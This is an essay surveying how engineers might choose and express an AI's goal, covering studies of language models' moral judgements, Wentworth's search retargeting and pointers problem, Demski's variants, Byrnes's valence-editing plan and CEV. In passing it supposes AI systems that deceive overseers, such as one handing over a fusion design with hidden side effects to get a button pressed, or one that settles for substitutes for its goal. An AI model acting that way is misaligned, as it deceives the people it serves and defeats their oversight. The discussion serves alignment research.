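In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' moral judgements extend to new cases. They took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier studies and changed the meaning of each with a small edit, sometimes to a single letter. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models to rate both.

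The models' average ratings on the original descriptions correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.2 points between versions, while those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed by 0.4.

| Behaviour, before and after the change | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
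| Campaigned to free wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the lift before an elderly neighbour (mosquito) could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Some of these look more like misreadings than different values. GPT-4o-mini may have taken "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although the instructions said that odd wording wasn't a mistake. The four models are also old, and newer ones may read more carefully. But one of the four, Centaur, had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, and this extra training didn't help it match people on the reworded descriptions (0.61, against 0.64 for the model it started from).

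Suppose a search used GPT-4o-mini's ratings to choose the most ethical of the 30 acts. With the original descriptions, it would choose shielding a partner from falling debris, which people rated 3.12, while their own favourite scored 3.40. With the reworded descriptions, it would find three acts tied at 3.85: shielding one's money from falling debris (which people rated 0), paying off the debts of a friend who had spent a lot on hush money (1.14), and volunteering at a fallout shelter (2.24). People's own favourite among the reworded acts scored 3.01. The search's choice would therefore score 0.28 points below people's favourite with the original descriptions, and could score about 3 points below it with the reworded ones.

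None of this shows that the models went wrong because they are built differently from people, but Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align AI that resembles the human brain, gives a reason to think the difference could matter. The revised series described in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* traces all human motives, including kind ones, to evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If that is right, a person can judge a new case using the mechanisms that produced their old judgements, while a model may have only a summary of those judgements. A model could in principle learn to simulate the mechanisms, but familiar cases do little to encourage this.

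### Would people agree with each other?

Although people are built almost alike, it isn't clear that they would extend their values in the same way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AI. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city. Nearly all moral systems say to give to charity and not to steal from the poor, because people developed them from the same ordinary cases. Beyond those cases, the systems diverge widely, like railway lines that end on opposite sides of the map.

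Carlsmith gives the example of two kinds of utilitarian, one who wants as much happiness as possible and one who mainly wants to prevent suffering. They think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's reflection to lead it astray because reality corrects false beliefs but not unusual values. Many different sets of values are consistent, and nothing in the world pushes a mind from one to another. Carlsmith replies that this is true of people too. He considers the hypothesis that people would converge if they all reflected convenient and so far undefended. But he thinks many people would produce a far better future than an AI that wanted paperclips would with the same power.

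If Carlsmith is right, minds that share an architecture can still disagree, and a different architecture may not guarantee disaster. How bad a different extension would be depends on how much of the future's value would survive small errors. Yudkowsky thinks very little would. For example, a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat one ideal experience forever. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be happy with that future.

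*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that language models' verdicts on moral dilemmas change with the language of the question. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had also judged, the models' decisions had only sparse and inconsistent links to those speakers' moral values. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), training mainly on English text can skew models towards the values of rich Western societies. A model's concept of "human values" might therefore reflect some people's values more than others'.

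### What people would want after enough thought

The commenter under Wentworth's post concluded that engineers would need an indirect target unless the AI shared our architecture. The usual candidate is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as far as their wishes then agreed. CEV extends the last reading of the request for a flight to Sydney to everybody. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky writes that such an AI "wants exactly what we extrapolated-want", so it would be safe even if nobody could correct it.

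CEV would answer the objection about architecture, because the AI would only have to predict where people's reflection would lead, not reflect as they do. But the commenter doubted that CEV is a simple concept that a model would learn without being taught, and found it hard to imagine how to point a search at it even if the model had been taught. Models form concepts that help them predict, and no text records what people wanted after extrapolation, because nobody has been through it. Reading about CEV gives today's models a concept of the proposal, but not of what it would recommend.

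Byrnes rejected CEV as a target for a related reason. The closest things to it in his own mind are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, and if someone described a future to him, he would have no idea whether it matched CEV. He doesn't expect a plan to work if it relies on an AI recognising what resembles CEV.

A search can also find its target by following a procedure, without relying on resemblance. Someone who couldn't recognise the trillionth prime number can still look for it if they know a procedure that leads to it. Engineers could define CEV by a procedure too, such as a simulation in which careful people deliberate for a thousand years, starting from the Earth as it is today. The model would then need concepts of physics and computation, which are more likely to be natural than "love". But nobody could run the simulation in time to use its answer. The search would have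 to act on guesses about the answer, and those guesses would depend on how well the model understood the way people reflect, which was the original problem.

The commenter who had posed the test with the Riemann hypothesis thought it extremely unnatural for a mind's values to depend on what an alien species wants, as an AI's would if it cared about whatever people want. They also considered the more modest target of making uploads (working copies of human minds on computers), who could help ban more advanced AI and would extend human values themselves. The commenter rejected this because rival developers would probably build dangerous systems first. The engineers would also have to stop the AI while it was capable enough to make uploads but not much more capable, a stage that might last only a few days.

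### An AI that is fond of human flourishing

Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* proposes a less ambitious target than CEV. The plan is for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can) whose learning algorithms resemble those a brain uses during its lifetime.

He starts with a person who comes to love the moon because someone she greatly admires says it is wonderful. On his account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a valence, or degree of appeal. Thoughts about the moon now have a higher valence, so she collects moon-themed cards, applies to become an astronaut and would try to stop a villain from blowing up the moon.

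To aim an AI at human flourishing, engineers would edit its network. The AI will have learned the concept from human language, so they would find the activity that goes with it and give that activity a very high valence. They might set the valence of everything else to zero. This resembles search retargeting, but they wouldn't have to find a single outermost goal to overwrite, because valence affects every thought the AI has about what to do.

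Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, meaning one much better than today's world, not the best possible one. He has no strong reason to think it would fail, and says it is the least bad plan he knows. He argues that the AI wouldn't trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge any such scheme by its present values, which favour real flourishing.

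He has no firm answer to several other problems. If only "human flourishing" has valence, the AI may neglect useful habits such as recharging its batteries. If engineers let those habits acquire valence too, the AI might later decide it cares about them instead. The AI might also stop people from turning into something it no longer counted as human. If its concept of human flourishing split as it learned more, the engineers could not control which part it kept.

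A commenter doubted the answer about self-deception, because people often settle for substitutes. Some bodybuilders inject a substance that only looks like muscle, and people who value peace may avoid every argument until their conflicts get worse. If someone wants to protect the moon, but her concept of it also covers a white paper circle on her ceiling, she has little reason to accept a correction, because the circle is easier to protect than a distant rock. She defends the bad concept as firmly as she would a good one, like the AI that counts cubic zirconia as diamond.

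In Byrnes's simple model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose "human flourishing" has a valence of 10 and everything else has a valence of 0. If the concept makes up 60% of the thought of a vaccination campaign and 70% of the thought of a festival in honour of human flourishing, the AI prefers the festival by 7 to 6. The number of people who benefit affects the AI's preference only if it makes the concept more prominent in the thought.

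He preferred "human flourishing" to "I am being corrigible and helpful" partly because the concept is easier to find in the network. Engineers could record the network's activity while the AI watches a video of someone talking about human flourishing. To find the activity for "I am being corrigible", they would have to catch the AI being sincerely corrigible, and they can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is sincere. He concedes that the videos might lead them to pick out "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'" instead, and he would use interpretability to check.

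Byrnes spends most of his time on a different problem, how human social instincts work. The commenter who raised the architecture objection made an exception for Byrnes's research because it might produce an AI built more like a person. Another commenter replied that sharing our architecture would make an AI more likely to have human value concepts, but wouldn't make it easier to aim the AI at them.

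### What an engineer would find

Byrnes's worry about finding the words instead of the concept is realistic. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the parts that produce moral verdicts in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had the models complete sentences ending in "is morally". Other pairs concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

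The researchers copied the outputs of individual components from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how far the verdict moved. The components that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered just as much for verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs, and 0.90 times when the sentence left out "morally". Adding a single direction to a model's internal state moved all these verdicts together, along with verdicts about how good a thing was. The learned features that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally".

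An engineer who searched for moral goodness by looking for whatever changes moral verdicts would probably find something closer to "good" in general. A planner aimed at that might give up kindness to get elegance. But the models do represent the difference between moral goodness and other kinds. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was a matter of, the models gave the annotators' answer for 81% to 92% of prompts. In seven of the eight models they tested, removing the direction for moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% and affected other preferences less or not at all. These edits changed which word a model preferred at the end of a sentence, which is very different from changing what a planner tries to achieve.

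*Value Entanglement* (2026) found a similar mixture in models' ratings of sentences. People's ratings of how moral and how grammatical the sentences were had almost no correlation (0.05), but in some open models the two ratings rose and fell together. The closed models tested didn't show this. The affected models' moral ratings still matched people's closely (0.91 to 0.98) and were unrelated to how grammatical the sentences were, so morality had apparently influenced their grammar ratings instead. Checking only the moral ratings would have missed the problem.

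Values also come in degrees, and a search needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used 251,334 human judgements to grade how typical everyday situations are of ten categories, such as care, harm and betrayal. It found that language models preserve these human categories only weakly.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority, in three open models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. He then compared the probes' directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their average similarity was 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the models represent the concerns as distinct but related. He found no sign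 that the models group the concerns as moral psychologists predict, but with only six concerns the test couldn't have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. A language model also wrote the sentences he used, so the probes may partly reflect how such models write about morality.

He then trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. The direction for each dilemma came partly from the directions for its two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. He concludes that the model represents the tension but not a resolution. Prediction may require no more than this, since a model can continue the nurse's story well by knowing that readers will be torn. A planner in her position has to decide whether to give the painkiller, so a target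 built from "care" and "authority" would also need a rule for choosing between them.

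## Does expressing the target bring back the question of which target to choose?

If engineers wrote a rule for how the nurse should weigh kindness against the hospital's regulations, they would be deciding something that the words "human values" leave open. They would be doing so while finding the target inside the model, which looks like a technical step. Wentworth described the underlying difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), two years before he proposed search retargeting.

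### What people's values are about

Wentworth imagines a person who reasons perfectly. She has a model of the world made of variables, X, some of which cause others, and she takes the action a that gives the highest value of:

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here u(X) is how much she values the world when the variables are X, do(a) means that she takes action a, and E is the average over everything she thinks might follow. She observes very few of these variables. She infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches her eyes, so they are latent variables, like the bias of Carol's coin. Wentworth claims that u depends mostly on variables like these. For example, she cares whether her neighbour is happy, and the light bouncing off his face matters to her only as evidence of that.

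She may never find out what u is. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, she would like him to be living happily somewhere, but may never learn whether he is. She usually doesn't try to work u out either. When she decides whether to send her niece £50, she only has to estimate what the gift would change, and it changes nothing for a stranger in Mumbai. She still wants the stranger to be happy, but nobody could discover this by watching her choices.

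Suppose she also wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts. She wants them to really be happy, not just to think they are. Wentworth calls it a type error (a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input) to talk about her values "actually being satisfied" outside the model in which she defined them. The pointers problem, as he poses it, is to find which variables in the world or in another mind's model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in hers, and to say what "correspond" should mean. If an AI built to help her plans with her model, it inherits her mistakes about the world, but if it plans with its own better model, it may have nothing to put into u.

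Trees are an easier target than ghosts because looking at one tree tells you about others. Wentworth expects that even an alien would notice this pattern, and he tries to make the idea exact in his later work on natural latents. But people also have concepts of things that don't exist, and a language model trained on many ghost stories would probably contain something an engineer could identify as "ghost". A search aimed at the happiness of whatever that structure stands for might rate every plan the same, or it might favor plans that get people to write more cheerful ghost stories.

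Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She misses a genocide in a distant country because it isn't in the pictures. When she does see mass graves, they are usually in news reports, so the AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news. The AI could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she can't foresee their consequences and may not have the concepts to understand them, just as a medieval philosopher would struggle to rank plans for genetic engineering.

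### Five difficulties under one name

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher whose earlier posts named the pointers problem, found that readers were using the name for several things. He separated them in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). He was writing about AI that learns human values, not about retargeting, so the last column of this table extends his list.

| Difficulty | What goes wrong | Would it help to read the model's internals? |
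|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People judge options too poorly for their verdicts to be the target | No, because someone still has to say what a better verdict would be |
| Compressed pointer | Nobody can write out human values in full, so the AI needs a short description that leads to them | Yes, if the model already has a concept that fits |
| Identifiability | Many different sets of values explain the same behaviour | Partly |
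| Ontology mismatch | People's values use concepts the AI doesn't have | It would reveal the mismatch but not what to do about it |
| Manipulation | An AI that is unsure of people's values may gain by making them easier to satisfy | No, because this depends on the target |

Retargeting has the most to offer on the problem of identifiability. A man who orders coffee instead of tea may value coffee at 5 and tea at 2, and choose well. He may also value them at −5 and −2, and always pick the worse option. Both explanations predict the same orders. Stuart Armstrong, whose result Demski cites, showed that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve problems of this kind. An engineer who can see how an AI models the man might find out which explanation the AI uses, which watching the man could never reveal.

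Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden thing that causes low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Many psychologists think there is no such hidden cause, only a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI might model every link between those problems and have no variable for depression. Demski doesn't want the AI to aim at convincing people that their depression has gone, or to fall back on the cruder human model.

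Suppose the AI is choosing between three treatments, and scores them out of 10 on things that people expect to improve together when depression lifts:

| Treatment | Sleep, energy and concentration | Mood | No relapse within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 |

An engineer who writes "cure her depression" in the AI's concepts has to say which column matters most, because each column favours a different treatment. A patient who thinks of depression as one thing has never had to make that choice.

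One approach is to look for the most faithful translation between the two sets of concepts. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, partly because there may be no good translation, in which case he would rather the AI fail gracefully than use the best of the bad ones. In a comment on the 2020 post, Wentworth told him that a general method for matching concepts was probably achievable, provided it could report that it had found no match. De Blanc's method couldn't do this because it always returned a score, so it valued glass at 0.64 of a diamond.

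Demski would rather start from the patient's own standards. She might trust a psychiatrist's estimate of how depressed she is over her own if he also had a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. Similarly, people could come to believe that an AI tracks the things they care about better than they do. Demski suggests that the AI should use whatever models people would count as better at this by their own standards. That would move the choice between the columns from the engineer to the patient, which most people would prefer. But the engineer would then need a pointer to the patient's standards, and she may never have thought about those either.

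He also made the ghost example harder. In the new version, people try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and they explain honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in those terms. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep all their values and drop the explanation, drop everything the ghosts had justified and keep pleasure, beauty and dancing, or go through their values one at a time. They wouldn't trust their first reaction. One commenter wasn't worried, because most of anyone's values don't depend on ghosts, and people would go on protecting their families. That is probably true of ghosts, but less obvious for a concept such as "person" or "wellbeing", on which many other values depend.

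### Having a concept and pointing at it

Another commenter asked why this should be hard for a very capable AI, which will presumably understand English perfectly well. Wentworth answered that he needs the AI to do what he means as well as know it. In his example, he trains an AI to get him to press a button and promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. Even if the AI understands exactly what he has in mind, it will still be willing to hand over a design with side effects he won't notice until after he has pressed the button.

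The commenter thought this was a different problem. You could explain human happiness to an alien until you both agreed completely on what it is, and the alien might still not care about it. Finding the concept and getting the alien to care seemed to him like separate jobs. How to get an alien to act also depends on the alien. One might obey any command it understands, another might need rewards, and a third might need brain surgery.

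Wentworth replied that all of these cases involve the same task. The obedient alien needs a command that covers everything it wouldn't guess for itself, and the surgeon has to know which neurons correspond to the concept and be sure that they will continue to. Search retargeting corresponds to the surgeon's case, so even if a model certainly contains the concept people want, that only makes it possible to point the search at it. People still have to find which part of the model represents the concept.

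### The argument, step by step

1. To retarget a search, engineers have to write the target in the model's own concepts.
2. To write it, they have to pick one structure, or one combination of structures, from several that people would describe in the same words.
3. These rivals lead to different actions in some situations, so whoever picks one of them decides what the AI will serve there.
4. The question of which target to choose therefore comes back while the engineers are writing the target.

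A man has asked his shopping assistant to stop buying him cigarettes. To predict him well, the system behind it needs to represent what he has said he wants (no cigarettes), what he will want on Saturday night (two packets), and what he would want if he thought it over (perhaps nicotine patches and a later quitting date). All three are his wishes, just as all four readings of the request for a flight to Sydney were the traveller's. They lead to the same purchases of bread, milk and washing powder, so the engineers can't tell which one they have picked by checking a pointer against his ordinary shopping.

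Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and considers the differences significant. The model's variables may not divide along the same lines, but an engineer who has decided on "what the user wants" still has to say which of the six she means.

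Perhaps she could avoid picking by aiming the search at all the rival targets together. A forum commenter suggested adding up the logarithms of the scores each plan gets from them, which ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the scores. He preferred this to judging each plan by its worst score, because an AI that did that would often have no reason to make an improvement that left the worst score unchanged. He doubted that an AI could keep track of every possible target. Someone else replied that planners already cope with huge numbers of possible plans.

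Which of the three treatments for depression the AI picks depends on how it combines the scores. If it adds them, it picks A, with 18 against 17 and 16. If it compares the treatments by their worst scores, it picks C, and if it multiplies the scores, it picks B, with 135 against 128 and 70. The engineer no longer has to choose a column but now has to choose a rule, and the patient's treatment depends on that choice just as much.

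### Removing one problem out of two

Defenders of search retargeting can accept all of this, since Wentworth never claimed that the method picks the target. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he complains that other proposals only move the hardest part of alignment from one place to another, and claims that retargeting removes part of the problem.

Whether Wentworth's claim about inner alignment holds depends on what counts as outer alignment. Suppose the engineers sensibly decide to aim at what the smoker would want on reflection, but pick the structure for what he will want on Saturday. The search then pursues the target they gave it, and he gets his cigarettes. From outside, this looks like the agent that learned to chase red things when people wanted it to find doors. Wentworth would call it a failure of outer alignment, because the search pursued the target it was given.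 In the thread under *The Pointers Problem*, he said that outer alignment, as he thinks of it, is mostly the pointer problem. On that definition his claim holds, but outer alignment then includes a large technical job as well as a decision about what people want.

That is still progress, because an engineer with a written target has only that target to inspect, while someone who trains a model on rewards has to worry about every goal that would have earned the same score. Retargeting doesn't create the ambiguity. A company that rewards its shopping assistant for satisfied customers has also chosen between Saturday's wishes and Monday's, probably without noticing.

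### Can the choice wait?

Wentworth's yearly plans give a better answer, which is that nobody should choose a target yet. Until 2022 he mostly aimed to get AI to learn human values. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he aimed instead to find out which of several targets an AI's internal language can naturally express, and called that "the main question which determines what we should target". People might answer it mathematically, by finding a precise and robust formulation of a target, or by experiment, if the concept turns up in a trained model. *The Plan − 2023 Version* and *The Plan − 2025 Update* also leave the choice until that question is answered.

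His research didn't change when the list of targets grew, because he thinks all of them require a better understanding of abstraction. He compares his position to that of someone in 1940 who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier. Whatever the design turned out to be, it would help to make prototypes quickly from odd materials and see how charge moved through them. Researchers can put off choosing a target while they do this kind of work.

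Developers may not be able to wait as long. In 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that the field would turn mainly to decoding the internal language of neural networks within a year or two. By the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope that the field would come together and speed up. The 2025 plan still lists "What representations are natural?" as an open problem, so the experiment meant to inform the choice is some way off. If advanced AI arrives soon, Wentworth expects to hand some of the research to AI systems, whose users will have to tell real progress from slop. Anyone who retargeted one of those systems would have to choose its target before the research meant to guide the choice was finished.

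Waiting also leaves part of the choice to whoever picks the training data. If their choices determine whether a model distinguishes what people say they want from what they would want on reflection, they affect which targets are available, probably without thinking of it as a decision about targets.

### When the method picks the aim

If the choice of target depends on what the model can express, the method of alignment shapes its goal. Gabriel argues that the technical and moral sides of the problem are interrelated. *AI, Values, and Alignment*, a reader's notes on his paper, quotes his remark that the methods people use to build AI may influence which values they can encode. The notes mention attempts to build utilitarian theories into AI with reinforcement learning, and suggest that rights are harder to build in. Someone who chose the training method first might end up with utilitarianism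 without finding it convincing.

It is reasonable to give some weight to how likely engineers are to express a target correctly. Suppose human values would be worth 100 as a target if written correctly, corrigibility 50 and human mimicry 10, and a mistake would make any of them worth nothing. If the engineers' chances of getting them right are 20%, 70% and 95%, the expected worths are 20, 35 and 9.5. Corrigibility is then the best choice, even though human values would be worth more if written correctly and mimicry is the easiest to write.

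But expressibility supplies only the percentages. Someone still has to choose the 100, the 50 and the 10, and people disagree about them. Anyone who fears what a powerful owner would do with an obedient AI might put corrigibility below 29, and then human values would be the better target even at a 20% chance. Setting these numbers brings back the original question of which target to choose, and work on the model won't answer it.

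Wentworth does do some of this in advance. He lists only targets that he thinks might be useful, and *The Plan − 2022 Update* still treats learning human values as the main long-term aim, so he is using expressibility to choose between candidates that have already passed a rough test. Even so, one commenter on the 2025 plan told him he needed to think a lot more concretely about the goal he wanted to give the AI. His list of four phrases is enough to start looking, but may not be enough to recognise the right structure, since several structures could fit each phrase.

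### Letting the model work out what people mean

Engineers might skip the search through internal structures and tell the model what they want in plain English. A commenter under *The Pointers Problem* pointed out that when you ask a robot that runs on a language model to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table, even though nobody gave it a mathematical pointer to butter. It doesn't fetch better butter from farther away or turn the universe into computers to be more certain of success.

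Another forum commenter gave a reason to expect this. A language model builds its picture of the world by learning to work out what people mean and what they will say next, so it can identify what we are referring to even if its concepts don't match ours. He thought engineers could simply ask it to do what people would collectively want. The main weakness he saw was instability, because a stray passage in the model's input can change how it interprets the request. He gave this as one reason to find the relevant structure inside the model after all.

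Leo Gao, who wrote the post about trees and their convincing fakes, *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, thinks that pointing in natural language "just passes the buck". If an engineer tells a model to "plant real trees", some machinery in the model turns the word "real" into one of the model's own variables. That variable may stand for trees, or for whatever would pass an inspection. Training has already determined which, and the engineer would have to look inside the model to find out. If she adds "I mean actually real", the same machinery has to interpret those words too.

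Leaving the interpretation to someone else isn't always a mistake. People do it whenever they hire a lawyer, and a model that understands people well may interpret a vague request better than the engineer would have. For butter, every sensible interpretation leads to the same dish. Problems arise when good interpreters could disagree. In the forum post *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an eighteenth-century altruist who is wondering whether to give up meat asks you if animals have souls. You could explain that souls aren't really what he cares about, but you might lose his attention within half a minute. Or you could say yes, because you think he is worried about whether animals can suffer.

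If you say yes, you have decided what his question was about. You may well be right, but someone who thought he was asking about the afterlife would have given a different answer and been just as sure it was helpful. One reader of the post doubted that our replacement concepts are much better than his. We say we care about suffering, then that suffering is a felt experience, and then we can't explain any further.

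A model that turns "do what the smoker wants" into an action has to make the same kind of decision. Plain English therefore saves engineers the work of writing the target, but the model and the people who trained it still have to make the choice. *The Plan − 2023 Version* accepts that people might describe a model's concepts in natural language, but treats checking that the description means to people what the concept means in the model as a central problem. Ideally, Wentworth would like the description to be mathematical.

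### Which step carries the argument?

Engineers can't avoid the first step of the argument, because a search can only use what is in the model. But the existence of rival structures doesn't by itself bring back the choice of target. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, for example, an engineer wants to make sure that a device doesn't leak its internal signals by radio. She could require zero correlation between the signals and the radio noise, or zero mutual information, which means that nothing about the signals can be learned from the noise.

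An engineer who wants a device to leak nothing about a signal could write her target as zero correlation between the signal and the device's output, or as zero mutual information. If the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device emits its square, the correlation is exactly zero, yet an eavesdropper learns whether the signal was 0, which is about 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. Zero correlation is therefore the wrong way to write her target. She can tell this from her original goal of no leaks, so she doesn't have to reconsider what she wants.

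Diamonds are mostly like this too. Someone who adopts Yudkowsky's definition can tell which of the rival concepts in the table of stones she meant, even if it is hard to find in the model. The smoker's wishes are different, because "what the user wants" was never precise enough to pick out one of them. "Cure her depression" is also too imprecise when the person who has that goal thinks depression is a single thing.

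So the argument depends on the claim that the words people used to choose a target don't already settle which of the rival candidates they meant. If the words do settle it, engineers only have to find the right structure to express the target. Otherwise, they have to keep choosing, and the more disputed cases there are, the more of the target they will be inventing. This is true, to different degrees, of user intention, corrigibility and human values.

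Engineers can still use the same three steps for every target, so retargeting can be target-agnostic as a method. It can't reach a target that the model has no concept of, as when the robot's planner had no concept of a visitor. But engineers can't leave the whole choice of target until the technical work is done. They might wait to decide between corrigibility and human values until they have seen what a model contains. They can't write the target first and decide afterwards what the AI should serve, because writing a target like either of these involves making most of that decision.
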